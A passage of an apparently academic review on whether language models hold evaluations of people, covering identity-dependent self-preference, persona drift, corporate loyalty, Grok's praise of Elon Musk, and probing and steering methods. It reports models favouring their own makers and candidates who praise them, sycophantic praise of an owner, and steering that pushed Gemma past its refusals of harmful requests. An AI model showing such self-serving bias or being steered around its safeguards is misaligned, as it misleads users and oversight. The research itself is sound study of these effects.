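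| Gemini 2.0 Flash: Pichai over Amodei | 0.973 | 0.959 | 0.966 | 0.007 |

GPT-4o's choice between chatbots depended almost entirely on its assigned identity, since its base was close to 0.5. Its choice between executives depended much more on who the executives were. Gemini's preference for Pichai hardly changed.

Gemini's scores were already near the top of the scale, so they had little room to rise. Log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), allow for this by stretching the scale near its ends. In log-odds, the false identity lowered Gemini's score for Pichai over Altman by 0.34 and GPT-4o's score for Altman over Pichai by 1.82, so the difference between the models isn't just a ceiling effect.

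The preference could still have persisted because the model did not fully adopt the false identity. Lehr and colleagues had the models do the same task with words such as "me" and "mine" against "they" and "theirs". When Gemini was told that it was ChatGPT, it still put its real name with the "me" words 44 per cent of the time, so it seems to have been confused about its identity rather than to have adopted the new one. When told that it was Claude, it did so only 4 per cent of the time, yet its preference for Pichai over Amodei, the head of Claude's maker, barely changed. This is the study's best evidence that a model's evaluation of a person can survive a change of identity.

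Missing answers make the GPT-4o figures less certain. The model completed the comparison of Altman and Pichai in only 193 of 240 runs as ChatGPT and 155 of 240 as Gemini. If we count every missing run as a neutral 0.5, the scores become about 0.40 and 0.24. The shift is then smaller, but the preference for Pichai remains.

The base could come from these men's reputations or their names and still survive a change of identity, so the study doesn't show that it is an evaluation of what they have done. Lehr and colleagues suggest that the base reflects fame, because Amodei was the least known and came last. But fame doesn't obviously explain why Pichai ranked above Altman, who may just have had worse press. The names may also matter, since the task involves word associations and "Sundar" means "beautiful" in Hindi.

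Lehr and colleagues also did not measure the base directly. They compared the executives only under the two identities, so the average is the right base only if the ChatGPT identity shifts the model's preference toward Altman as much as the Gemini identity shifts it toward Pichai. Repeating the comparison with no identity, and again after telling the model that it is Kingo, would show whether GPT-4o still prefers Pichai when neither man is its boss.

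### A job candidate who praises the chatbot

Lehr and colleagues also tested whether the assigned identity affects judgements of ordinary people. A user, posing as an executive, asked for help assessing Jordan Lee, who had a business degree and two years' experience in marketing. In one version, Jordan thought that a GPT model would revolutionise life on Earth and that a rival model was mediocre and overrated. The other version swapped the two models and changed nothing else about Jordan.

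On a seven-point scale, GPT-4o gave these average ratings:

| What GPT-4o was told | Jordan praises GPT | Jordan praises Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| It is ChatGPT | 5.17 | 4.98 |
| It is Gemini | 5.05 | 5.12 |

Gemini 2.0 Flash showed the same pattern, as did both models when the rival was Claude. In all eight comparisons, the model gave a higher rating to the candidate who praised its assigned identity. The gaps were small, from 0.06 to 0.26 points, but the ratings varied so little that these gaps would often decide between two otherwise identical candidates. When GPT-4o was told that it was ChatGPT, a randomly chosen rating of the candidate who praised GPT was higher than a randomly chosen rating of the candidate who praised Gemini about 72 per cent of the time.

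These gaps can't come from a lasting attitude towards Jordan, because the models knew nothing about Jordan beforehand and their preference changed when their assigned name did. Self-preference is a plausible cause, but a model told that it is ChatGPT could also infer that the employer uses ChatGPT, and a manager who considers the firm's software mediocre might be a slightly worse fit. Telling the model that it is ChatGPT but that the firm uses Gemini would separate these explanations.

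### Whether the controls rule out role-play

The system prompt that identifies a model also mentions its name, which might be enough to bring good associations to mind. Psychologists call this priming. If priming explained the results, "You are not ChatGPT" should help GPT nearly as much as "You are ChatGPT". Lehr and colleagues tried three wordings on GPT-4o and measured its preference for GPT over Gemini:

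| How the prompt described GPT-4o | Told it was not ChatGPT | Told it was not Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| "A different prominent large language model" | 0.418 | 0.771 |
| No description, only that it was not any model from that company | 0.504 | 0.378 |
| "A major LLM from a different family" | 0.444 | 0.816 |

None of these comes close to the original scores of 0.943 and 0.002, so priming can't be the main cause. But the direction depends on the wording, and in the middle row GPT-4o leaned towards Gemini after reading that it was not Gemini, as priming would predict. Lehr and colleagues accept that priming may contribute.

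Role-play is harder to rule out. GPT-4o might favour Gemini when told that it is Gemini because it is imitating how a chatbot called Gemini would probably behave. Lehr and colleagues reasoned that a model playing a requested role should drop the bias if the role included being "neutral and unbiased". When they added those words, GPT-4o's scores were 0.835 as ChatGPT and 0.009 as Gemini, only slightly less extreme than before, and Gemini's bias didn't shrink at all.

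This doesn't settle the matter, because the task gave the model no good way to be neutral. The model had to give a name after every word and was told not to answer randomly. Refusing was the clearest way to comply with the request for neutrality, and GPT-4o refused in 65 of 480 runs with this instruction and in 91 of 480 when told only to be neutral. Lehr and colleagues report these refusals but exclude them from the scores. A model playing the role of Gemini would also still be playing that role when told to be neutral.

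They also replaced the names with pronouns and removed the system prompt. GPT-4o scored 0.999 for words such as "I" and "me" over words such as "they" and "other", and Gemini scored 0.780. Lehr and colleagues argue that this can't be role-play because nobody had assigned a role. But on Marks and colleagues' account, the models had already learned the role of the Assistant in training, and a helpful assistant might well pair "me" with "good". The contrast is also lopsided, since "other" and "not me" may have worse associations than "me" in ordinary writing.

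A better control would be to ask GPT-4o, with no identity assigned, to predict how a chatbot called Kingo would complete the task. If it predicts that Kingo would give itself all the good words, simulating Kingo is enough to explain the result. If it predicts an even split but still favours Kingo when told that it is Kingo, role-play becomes a much less likely explanation.

The preference for a particular chatbot depends on the model's assigned identity, not on its weights alone. This may be less true of newer models if they learned their names in training, since that part of the persona is then in their weights. Lehr and colleagues used GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash partly because these models easily misidentified themselves. By contrast, four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, named the right model family in 314 of 320 trials without any system prompt.

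### Keeping a persona

An attitude that belongs to a role can last only as long as the model plays that role. In *Stick to your Role!*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) told models to play 60 characters from Tolkien's books, such as Gandalf, or 50 real people. In each role, the model had a short conversation about a topic such as chess or grammar, then answered a 40-item questionnaire on ten values, including tradition and benevolence.

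The study measured two kinds of stability. Rank-order stability is the correlation between how the characters rank on a value after one topic and how they rank after another. It is high if Gandalf is more benevolent than the same characters whether he has been discussing chess or grammar. Profile stability is how consistently one character ranks its own values, and it is high if Gandalf always puts benevolence above tradition.

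Of the 21 models, the best had a rank-order stability of 0.43 for the fictional characters and 0.50 for the real people. Children followed from age 10 to 12 scored 0.57, and adults followed from 20 to 28 scored 0.66, even though they had years to change. Without an assigned role, the best model's profile stability was 0.84.

In longer conversations, the most stable model's rank-order stability fell from 0.42 after 3 messages to 0.15 after 43, while its profile stability held up. The characters had drifted towards a similar set of values. If the researchers had measured only profile stability, they would have found Gandalf very consistent and missed this convergence.

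These models date from 2023 and early 2024, and the questionnaire measured values, not attitudes towards people or groups. In a task closer to group attitudes, the characters chose how many coins to give beggars who were elves, dwarves, orcs, humans or hobbits. The best rank-order stability was 0.31, but this measures only whether one character stayed more generous than another towards each race. To find out whether a character such as Gandalf has an attitude towards orcs, researchers would have to compare what he gives orcs with what he gives elves.

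Other studies also found that personas drift. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a study in which Llama 2 70B departed significantly from its persona within eight rounds of talking to itself. *Point of Order* (2025) compared personas described in a prompt with personas trained into the weights, and measured how well each simulated speaker could still be recognised late in a long discussion. Recognition changed by 0.128 on average for the prompted personas and 0.080 for the trained ones. The trained personas did better in 12 of 18 matched comparisons. An assigned role can therefore become part of the model itself, and training a chatbot to play a partisan may make the partisan's dislikes last longer than prompting it would.

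A model's self-reports about its persona can also differ from its behavior. In *Stable Personas* (2026), Claude's self-report score for its default persona rose only from 18.4 to 19.4 between the sixth and eighteenth turns, while the observer score more than doubled, from 2.07 to 4.48.

### The default assistant inside the network

More recently, researchers have looked for personas in a model's internal activity. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the "persona vector", which researchers compute by subtracting the model's average activity when it doesn't display a trait from its average activity when it does. They can then track how far later answers lie in that direction, or shift the model's activity along it.

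In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used a similar method to locate the default assistant. They had three open-weight models answer 240 questions as each of 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and again as the default assistant. They subtracted the characters' average activity from the assistant's and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. Pushing the models away from the assistant's end made them more likely to adopt another identity. For example, when told to be an economist, Qwen 3 32B normally answered that Alibaba had developed it, but after a push it claimed to have been born in São Paulo.

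They then simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. Help with coding and writing kept the models close to the default assistant, while therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI moved them away. The user's latest message accounted for 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in how close the next answer was to the default assistant, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous answer. So a model's position seems to depend more on what the user has just written than on where the model was before, and a practical question might bring it back.

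A researcher who asks about a politician after an hour of discussing philosophy may therefore be questioning a different character from the one who answers at the start of a new conversation. But the axis measures only how much the model resembles its default assistant. Lu and colleagues didn't test whether the economist from São Paulo shares the assistant's opinion of anyone.

### Keeping an evaluation across personas

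A model can keep its personas perfectly while its evaluation of a target changes with each one, or lose every persona while its evaluation stays the same. Suppose a model rates a chief executive out of 5, once as a union organiser and once as an investor, at the start of a conversation and again after 40 messages:

| | Organiser, start | Investor, start | Organiser, later | Investor, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
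| Keeps both personas, which disagree | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Loses both personas | 1.5 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Gives the same evaluation in every persona | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

In the top row, each role has a lasting attitude, but the model has none that both roles share. In the bottom row, the evaluation may belong to the weights, or the model may be playing both roles badly. The persona-consistency studies measure whether a model fits the top row or the middle one, but they provide little evidence about whether it fits the bottom row.

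Researchers could write the rating of target X in persona p as

A(X, p) = B(X) + D(X, p)

B(X) is the average rating of target X across personas, and D(X, p) is how far persona p's rating departs from that average. If the departures are small compared with the differences in B between targets, the evaluation persists across personas. This treats personas as a source of variation, in the same way as wordings. The two identities used by Lehr and colleagues are examples of personas. GPT-4o's answers about chatbots' names depended almost entirely on which identity it was given, while Gemini's ratings of Pichai stayed nearly the same under both.

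A good portrayal of a union organiser should probably disparage the chief executive, so if the model judges the executive more harshly as an organiser than as an investor, that shows only that it can play the roles. Roles with no obvious stake, such as a librarian, a plumber and a swimming teacher, make a fairer test. If all of them dislike the same executive and judge a comparable one more favourably, the dislike probably doesn't come from the roles. Researchers can also check whether a linear probe fitted in one persona still predicts evaluations in another.

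### The company's product and the company's model

The experiments on personas kept the weights fixed and changed the role. Comparing a chatbot with its underlying model instead tests whether an attitude belongs to the product. *Relative Bias* (2025) put questions on sensitive topics about Meta to Meta's own chatbot and to the downloadable version of Llama 4, the model the chatbot ran on. The chatbot's answers differed clearly from those of other companies' models, but the downloadable version's did not. This suggests that Meta added something to the chatbot, such as instructions or a filter, although the chatbot may also have used differently trained weights. The study measured how much the answers differed from other models' answers, so evasiveness would count as much as praise.

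In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested directly for favouritism by giving 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies. They used 25 kinds of prompt and scored how favourably each model discussed each story. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were milder about their own company's controversies than about other companies'. The study found no such evidence for Alibaba, Google or Meta, and the result for Meta fits the finding about the downloadable Llama 4. On a scale where 1 would mean total loyalty, xAI's models scored 0.15.

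Every model discussed the same stories, so a model that was gentle about all of them wouldn't look loyal. But the study doesn't show whether the loyalty belongs to the weights or to the identity. A model that identifies as Grok might protect xAI for the same reason that GPT-4o favoured OpenAI once it identified as ChatGPT. Repeating the experiment after telling Grok that it is Claude would help separate the two. If Grok then treated Anthropic gently, the loyalty would belong to the identity.

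### Grok's praise of Elon Musk

In November 2025 these possibilities became a public dispute. Users of X noticed that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, kept ranking Musk above other famous people. It did so regardless of the category, according to *Grok AI makes bizarre claims that Elon Musk is fitter than LeBron* (2025), a Reuters report in the Express Tribune. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* reports that Grok called Musk fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and smarter than Albert Einstein. xAI appeared to be deleting the posts.

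Musk said that "adversarial prompting" had manipulated Grok into saying absurdly positive things about him. Some users were baiting Grok with increasingly absurd comparisons, according to a Rolling Stone report cited in eWeek's *Elon Musk Tops Every Grok Matchup, No Matter the Prompt* (2025). But The Daily Beast's *Musk makes his Hitler loving chatbot praise him as a handsome genius* objected that many of the prompts were open-ended and that Grok seemed to praise Musk of its own accord.

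Both accounts could be true, since users had no reason to invent sillier contests until they knew who would win. Sycophancy towards the user can't easily explain why Musk keeps winning when the question doesn't hint at the answer. Asking the model to compare another technology executive with the same athletes and scientists would show whether the praise was specific to Musk.

Even a preference specific to Musk could have come from the product's instructions. Finke and Casper cite an earlier statement by xAI's head of engineering that someone had modified Grok's system prompt to block sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. This shows instructions had affected what Grok said about Musk before, but not that they caused the praise in November. The preference could also have come from retrieval, because one story in Finke and Casper's study describes Grok consulting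 Musk's posts before answering a question about Israel and Gaza.

Grok's identity may have contributed too. But the ChatGPT identity only narrowed GPT-4o's preference for Pichai over Altman. If Grok behaves similarly, its identity as a model from Musk's company would not be enough to make it rank him above LeBron James on fitness. Finke and Casper's results make a disposition in the weights more plausible, but they tested how models discuss news about companies, and the newest Grok model they tested may not have been the one that praised Musk.

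The screenshots can't settle this, because they come from the finished product, where all these influences act together. Someone with access to the same version of Grok could remove them one at a time:

| Change to Grok | Likely source if the praise stops |
|---|---|
| Replace leading questions with neutral ones | Provocation by users |
| Turn off search | The posts and pages Grok retrieved |
| Remove the company's instructions but keep Grok's name | The instructions |
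| Tell it that it is another company's chatbot | Its identity as Grok |

If the praise survived all four changes, it most likely came from the weights. A very quick fix would suggest that it came from the instructions instead, but deleting the posts doesn't change the instructions or the weights.

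## Looking for the evaluation inside the network

Someone with access to Grok's weights could also look for signs of a favourable view of Elon Musk before it writes any praise, in the network's activity as it processes his name. A language model passes text through a stack of layers. For each word or part of a word, every layer produces a list of numbers, which the next layer uses as input. In Google's Gemma 3 27B, each list has 5,376 numbers. If a model evaluates Musk favourably, the lists it produces for his name should differ systematically from those it produces for people it evaluates less favourably.

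### Building a linear probe

To build a linear probe, researchers need many items with known scores, such as 1,000 politicians whom the model has already rated. They run each item through the model, record the numbers x at one layer and one position in the text, and fit the formula

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

A computer adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the formula's scores come as close as possible to the known ones. The weights define a direction, and activity further along it gets a higher score.

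A formula with 5,376 weights can fit 1,000 ratings perfectly even if the ratings are random. Researchers therefore keep some items out of the fitting and test the probe on those. Leaving out a whole category is an even better test. If the model rates athletes higher than politicians, a probe fitted to those two groups may only be separating athletes from politicians, and it will then be useless for ranking scientists.

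Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) applied this procedure to tasks in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They had Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B choose which of two tasks to do, from a pool that included maths problems, stories and harmful requests, and used the choices to fit a utility for each task. They fitted a probe on 4,000 tasks, tuned it on 1,000 and tested it on another 1,000. The probe's scores correlated with the utilities at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. When they left a whole topic out of the fitting, the correlations were still 0.83 and 0.87.

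### Why researchers also steer

A successful probe shows that some information is present in the network's activity, but the model may not be using it. For example, a probe might be able to recover whether a politician's surname starts with a vowel, but this wouldn't show that the surname affects how the model evaluates the politician.

Steering tests whether the information matters. While the model is working, researchers add a multiple of the direction v to its activity:

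new activity = old activity + c × v

Suppose the activity has only two numbers, the probe's weights are 2 and −1, and its constant is 0.5. A senator's name produces the numbers 1.2 and 0.4, so her score is 2.4 − 0.4 + 0.5 = 2.5. Adding half the direction (1 and −0.5) changes the numbers to 2.2 and −0.1, and her score to 5.0. The arithmetic guarantees that the score rises, so the experiment tests whether the model then speaks better of her.

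Qwen shows why the steering test is necessary. Gilg and colleagues' probes predicted Qwen's preferences slightly better than Gemma's, but steering along the direction hardly affected Qwen's choices. Going from a strong negative push to a strong positive one raised the chance of choosing a task by 94 percentage points in Gemma and 6 in Qwen. The Qwen test covered only ten pairs of tasks, and the method may suit Qwen badly because Qwen sends each word through only some of its parts. Still, the probe results alone would have suggested a larger steering effect in Qwen than in Gemma.

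Gilg and colleagues gave Gemma a choice between two tasks and replaced its activity at the end of the user's message with activity from a version of the message that listed the tasks in the opposite order. In layers 28 to 34, this reversed the choice more than half the time. From layer 35 onwards it almost never did. A probe could still find the preference in those later layers, but the model apparently no longer used that information.

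Steering can also mislead, because a large enough push in any direction may disrupt a model. Researchers therefore need to compare the results with those of equally large pushes in random directions. Also, a direction that can change a model's choices may not be what normally determines them. When Gilg and colleagues removed their direction from Gemma's activity, 98 to 99 per cent of its choices stayed the same, probably because other directions carry enough of the same information.

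### Three tests of an evaluation

Gilg and colleagues call a pattern of activity an "evaluative representation" if it reflects how favourable something is to the model in its current context. They argue that such a pattern should predict what the model chooses, change when the model's evaluation changes, and alter the model's choices when researchers steer along it.

Prediction is the easiest test for a probe to pass for the wrong reason. Models usually avoid harmful requests, so a probe could predict many choices just by detecting harmful content. As a baseline, the researchers fitted the same kind of probe to the output of a text encoder, a separate network that turns text into numbers. The encoder had no part in the choices. The probes on Gemma and Qwen predicted preferences better than this baseline, especially for topics not used in fitting the probes.

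For the second test, they kept the tasks the same and changed the persona. They paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics and gave each a ready-made reply that did what the user asked. Gemma processed these conversations as its default assistant and as Damien Kross, a character who enjoys cruelty. The table gives the average score for harmful tasks minus the average for harmless ones:

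| Where the probe's numbers came from | Default assistant | Evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma's activity | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| The text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

The encoder received the same text, including the description of Kross, but still scored the harmful tasks lower, so the words alone don't easily explain why Gemma's scores reversed. However, the encoder's gap shrank by about two-thirds, and Gemma's scores clearly reversed only at the end of the reply. At the end of the user's message, and in Qwen at both points, the gap narrowed without changing sign.

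A smaller edit gives more convincing evidence. The researchers gave the models a ten-sentence biography to adopt and changed only the last sentence, for example from finding TED talks on AI fascinating to finding them dull. When they compared the two versions, the probe ranked the matching task first out of 50 in 36 of 40 cases for Gemma and 26 of 28 for Qwen. The other nine sentences were identical, so the general character of the text can't explain this result.

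In the third test, the researchers pushed Gemma's activity in the positive direction on the words describing one task and in the negative direction on the words describing the other. Gemma's chance of choosing the first task rose from about 1 per cent with the strongest reverse push to about 99 per cent with the strongest forward one. Pushing in random directions had no effect. The researchers chose the range of strengths to report after seeing the results, so the 1 and 99 per cent figures are less certain than the effect itself.

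The same direction also worked when Gemma played six other characters. It could even make Kross choose a helpful task, which is evidence that the direction does more than make the model obey its persona instructions. The personas therefore seem to share at least part of a scale but place the same tasks at different points on it. They don't share all of it, since the assistant's probe predicted Kross's preferences with a correlation of only 0.24. Assuming Kross had the assistant's preferences would have been worse, with a correlation of −0.15.

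### The same tests for people

All of this concerns which tasks a model prefers, and preferences about people are harder to measure this way. A model that would rather write a profile of Albert Einstein than of an obscure physicist may just have more to say about Einstein. Researchers would need to hold the task constant, for instance by asking which of two people with equally detailed records deserves an award.

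For the senator convicted of fraud, the three tests might look like this:

| Test | What researchers would do | What would count as passing |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts choices | Fit a probe to choices between hundreds of other people, then apply it to the senator and to professions left out of the fitting | It beats both a text encoder and the model's own estimates of each person's popularity |
| Changes with the evaluation | Add the appeal court's ruling to her record, and separately add only the news that voters now like her | Her score rises with her rating after the ruling and stays put after the news about voters |
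| Changes choices | Steer only at her name while the model compares her with another senator | The model favours her more, and its view of a third senator in the same text doesn't change |

Unlike the test with the biography, the second test in effect assigns the model a preference, by telling it that it finds something dull. If the researchers told the model that it disliked the senator, a lower score would show that the probe responds to evaluations, but not that the model had evaluated her beforehand.

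The probe also has to work in new conversations. If the model learned the evaluation in training, the probe should detect it when her name comes up without any biography, and her reading should be further along the scale than those of otherwise similar senators.

### Impressions of strangers and stereotypes of groups

The work closest to attitudes toward people uses two qualities from social psychology, warmth (how friendly and well-intentioned someone seems) and competence (how capable they seem). Judgments of both are beliefs about a person or group, so they may contribute to an attitude without being one.

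*Artificial Impressions* (Deas and McKeown, 2025) used probes to study what three small models encode about the author of a message. Asking the models had not worked well. Each model first wrote messages in the style of users with particular traits, such as "friendly and lazy". When a user then sent one of these messages and asked "What is your impression of me?", the models usually gave a flattering answer. Their answers about warmth matched the original traits 48 to 52 per cent of the time, which is about chance. When asked instead about the unnamed author of a text, their answers matched 62 to 81 per cent of the time.

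Probes on the models' activity identified warmth with 80 to 90 per cent accuracy and competence with 75 to 85 per cent, even among users whom the models described in the same polite terms. But this comparison may understate how informative self-reports are, because a model that always answers "warm" could still give that word a higher probability for some users than for others. Comparing those probabilities would remove the effect of flattery that applies equally to all users.

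It is also unclear whether the probes found an impression of the author or only the tone of the message. The example messages Llama 3.1 8B wrote as cold users tended to be rude, and those it wrote as incompetent users had spelling mistakes. A simple classifier that counted words did worse than the probes at most layers, which suggests that vocabulary doesn't fully explain the probes' results. Deas and McKeown treat "impression" as an analogy and don't suggest that the models actively perceive anyone.

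The probes' scores correlated with how the models answered 2,000 real users. Users who scored higher on warmth and competence received answers that a larger Llama model rated as better. In Llama 3.1 8B, a rise in the probability of competence from zero to 100 per cent was associated with about 69 per cent fewer hedging words, after controlling for the length of the message and the answer. However, a confused question may deserve a hedged answer whoever asks it. Deas and McKeown didn't steer the models, so they can't show that the model's impression of the user caused the hedging.

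Their most worrying result came from comparing texts in African American Language, a variety of English associated with many African Americans, with counterparts in the English typical of white Americans. This pairing controls for much of the content. The probes scored the African American Language versions as clearly less competent and slightly less warm. This could reflect a stereotype of the speakers, or the probes could be responding to informality, since the training messages labeled incompetent were often informal too. Testing informal texts in the white speakers' variety would help separate these explanations.

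In *SCoUT*, Wu, Li and Xue (2026) explicitly named 98 groups, ranging from doctors to goths, and asked models which of two groups was warmer and, separately, which was more competent. They repeated each comparison ten times, in both orders, and used the answers to place every group on a warmth scale and a competence scale. Doctors and teachers scored high on both, and criminals scored low on both. The models rated CEOs as competent but cold, and housekeepers as warm but less competent.

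When models rated the groups one at a time, over a third of the groups received the same warmth score. The comparisons separated those groups, though some of the separation may be tie-breaking. When the models reasoned first, their rankings correlated with each other at an average of 0.92 for warmth and 0.97 for competence, but the models could have learned the same tie-breaking habits from the same internet text.

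Wu and colleagues next looked for these scales in attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. They fitted a separate probe to each head, and the best ones ranked groups with correlations of 0.83 for warmth and 0.90 for competence. These figures are probably too high, because the researchers picked the best of thousands of heads and don't describe testing the probes on groups left out of the fitting. The probes also gave higher scores to words that people associate with warmth or competence, though they were fitted only on groups, and this is better evidence that the heads encode the two scales.

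Finally, they steered the warmth heads while the model wrote reviews of professors of different races and sexes. A classifier scored how much each review emphasised caring, cooperative qualities. The average score was 57.5 without steering, 86.7 with positive steering and 40.4 with negative steering. Positive steering raised the score for all eight groups, and negative steering lowered it for every group except Hispanic men.

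This shows that the heads can affect how warmly the model describes people, but not that a stereotype makes it describe a particular group coldly, since the same push made everyone's reviews warmer. Researchers could test whether a stereotype plays a role by removing the direction only where the group's name appears. If the reviews of different groups then became more alike, the stereotype probably contributed to the difference.

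### Whether a good–bad scale can be an attitude

The direction a probe finds may represent something broader than warmth, or even than preference. In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) had Qwen 2.5 14B support or oppose statements about contested issues, such as whether abortion should be legal. They found the direction along which the model's activity varied most, and the activity's position along it had a correlation of 0.89 with the model's decisions.

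Pushing the model's activity along this direction also changed whether it called news headlines positive or negative. It changed choices between words such as "correct" and "incorrect" but not between "apple" and "banana". The direction also distinguished true claims about alphabetical order from false ones. Positions along it correlated at 0.995 with positions along a direction derived only from true and false claims. Seven other models had a similar direction, which the researchers named the Valence–Assent Axis because it combines how good something is with whether the model agrees.

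Steering along this axis affected the models' reasoning as well as their verdicts. When the researchers steered a model towards the false claim that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet, it defended the claim by reasoning that "i" comes before "h". Likewise, a model's stated reasons for disliking a senator could result from its position on the axis rather than cause the dislike.

Fazio defines an attitude as an association between an object and an evaluation. The axis supplies only the evaluation, so it can't itself be an attitude toward the senator. The model has an attitude toward her only if her name reliably moves its activity along the axis, by a different amount than the names of comparable senators do, and that movement affects what the model writes about her.

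Because the axis combines goodness with agreement, a single reading can be misleading. A model that dislikes the senator may agree that she is corrupt, which pushes the reading up, while the unpleasant word "corrupt" pulls it down. The earlier formula for comparing two targets helps here. Suppose the readings for senator X are 0.4 after "X is honest" and 0.6 after "X is corrupt", and those for senator Y are 1.2 and −0.4. The difference between them is

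[(0.4 − 0.6) − (1.2 − (−0.4))] / 2 = −0.9

So the model evaluates X less favourably than Y. Agreement with an accusation now counts against the person accused, and the tone of the words cancels out as long as it affects the readings for both senators equally.

Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, show that a general good–bad direction can become attached to one object. They had models write short passages about two invented places with meaningless labels, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". They then ran the finished text through the model again, steering it in a good or bad direction only during the passages about one zone. With the steering off, they asked the model which zone it would continue in. The text was the same in every condition, so only the model's stored calculations from reading it could differ.

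The more positive the steering had been, the more the model favoured that zone. Asking which zone it would avoid reversed the effect. The pattern was clear in five of the seven models. In those five, steering along directions for unrelated contrasts, such as large and small, had smaller effects. The models had evaluations of particular targets that nobody could have found in the text, but these existed only within a conversation.

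Berg and Kaiser conclude that the steering mainly gave the zone itself a value that would influence anyone choosing between the zones. When the passages described visits by someone called Maya, steering changed the model's own choice by about as much as before. It also changed the model's prediction of what Sam, who had never been to either zone, would choose. An internal evaluation of a senator might work the same way, as a quality the model expects everyone to see in her.

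### Reputation, tone or character

In *Do bots feel bad?*, Williams (2026) criticises recent claims that language models have "functional valence", meaning states that play the role of pleasant or unpleasant feelings, whether or not the model feels anything. Williams accepts that researchers have found internal states that respond systematically to good and bad situations, but argues that these states might be preferences, value judgements, beliefs about someone else's feelings, or part of playing a character.

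One study that Williams reviews found patterns for emotions such as fear in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The same patterns appeared whether the emotion belonged to the assistant, the user or a character in a story. Williams argues that they therefore lack "mineness", the quality that separates being afraid from thinking that someone else is afraid.

Only part of this criticism applies to attitudes in the functional sense. Williams points out that a chess player can follow how well a game is going without feeling much pleasure or displeasure. The player is still evaluating the position. So if a probe has found a preference or a judgement of value, the model may well have an attitude, even if it has no feelings. But if the probe has found a belief about what voters feel, or a character's opinion, the case for an attitude is much weaker.

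Williams also distinguishes a scale that summarises a model's choices from an internal value that helps produce them. Fitted utilities are summaries, so they can't show on their own that such a value exists. Williams considers the steering results from Gemma the strongest evidence so far for an internal value, but notes that removing the direction changed little and that steering failed in Qwen.

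Each rival explanation calls for a different control:

| What the probe may have found | Control | Result that favours an evaluation of the target |
|---|---|---|
| The target's reputation | Invent people and vary their records and reputations separately | The score follows the record |
| The tone of the words | Keep the text the same and change only the name, and use several names for the same group | The score follows the person or group, whatever the name |
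| The character that the model is playing | Keep the text the same and change the role | The score survives in roles with no stake in the matter |
| Other people's feelings | Ask the model to predict the views of the target's supporters and opponents | The score matches the model's own choices better than either prediction |
| A general push towards positive language | Steer only at the target's name | Descriptions of other people in the same text stay the same |

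A text encoder is a useful extra control for tone, but researchers need to apply it at every position where they apply the probe. At the end of the user's message, the encoder separated harmful from harmless tasks better than Gemma's probe did. A researcher who tested only that position would have had little reason to think the probe detected more than the content of the text.

The control for character is harder to interpret when a model has been retrained. Gilg and colleagues trained a version of Qwen to be a sadist, instead of describing the character in a prompt. The default assistant's probe then failed almost completely, and its scores correlated with the sadist's preferences at −0.10. A new probe fitted to the sadist's own activity reached 0.71, so the sadist did have preferences that a probe could predict. If an old probe finds no dislike of a senator in a retrained model, the dislike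 may be gone, or the probe may no longer fit. Researchers should check that the probe still predicts evaluations the retrained model expresses openly.

### When the answer is neutral or refused

GPT-4o's "No preference" between countries could mean that it evaluated them equally, or that it had learned not to rank human lives. Researchers could use a probe to tell these apart without forcing the model to answer. They would fit the probe to the model's internal activity for people it rates freely, then apply it to people it declines to rate. Outsiders can do this with open-weight models, but not with a chatbot they can reach only through a website, because they need access to that activity.

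They would first need to show that the probe works on targets of this kind. It should separate Ted Bundy from Nicholas Winton, for example, before anyone takes equal scores for two politicians as evidence of neutrality. After that, the results might mean the following:

| Scores for the two politicians | Effect of steering at their names | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| About equal | Not needed | The model evaluates them about equally |
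| Different | Changes how it describes or chooses between them in other tasks | It evaluates them differently, and a trained rule keeps this out of its direct answers |
| Different | None | It has information that distinguishes them, such as their reputations, but may not use it |

The last row is the least certain, because steering also failed in Qwen, which had clear preferences between tasks.

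A low score may reflect the question rather than the politician. Gemma's probe gave harmful tasks low scores, so it might also give low scores to any request the model tends to refuse. Asking the same question about both politicians controls for this, because the question should lower both scores equally.

A model's activity before any steering is better evidence of its attitude than an answer it gives after being steered past a refusal. Steering Gemma positively along its preference direction raised its compliance with harmful requests from zero to 65 per cent. The same steering might get it to rate a politician, but it could also make the rating more favourable, so the rating should not be treated as the model's hidden opinion.

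A model's denial that it has inner states doesn't settle the matter either. Berg and Kaiser gave OLMo 2 32B a tool that cleared an unexplained "adjustment" to its activity. The model used the tool on about 35 per cent of turns under strong negative steering, compared with about 7 per cent under random steering and 4 to 5 per cent under positive steering. In one turn, it used the tool while also writing that as an AI it had no personal experiences. This shows that a model's internal state can affect what it does without any sign of it in the model's answer. The statement could still be true, since the model could respond to the steering without experiencing anything.

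## Whether the evaluation shows in how people are treated

In one test, OLMo 2 acted on an internal state while writing that it had no personal experiences. A model could likewise write that it regards men and women equally and then produce weaker reference letters for women. Researchers therefore have to look at the letters to test for the fourth mark of a strong attitude, its effect on behaviour.

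### Why attitudes predict single acts badly

Fishbein and Ajzen found that people's attitudes to religion predicted 100 religious acts taken together far better than any one of them. The arithmetic is simple. If a single act has a correlation of r with the attitude, and any two acts have a correlation of s with each other, the correlation between the attitude and the average of k acts is

r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)s)

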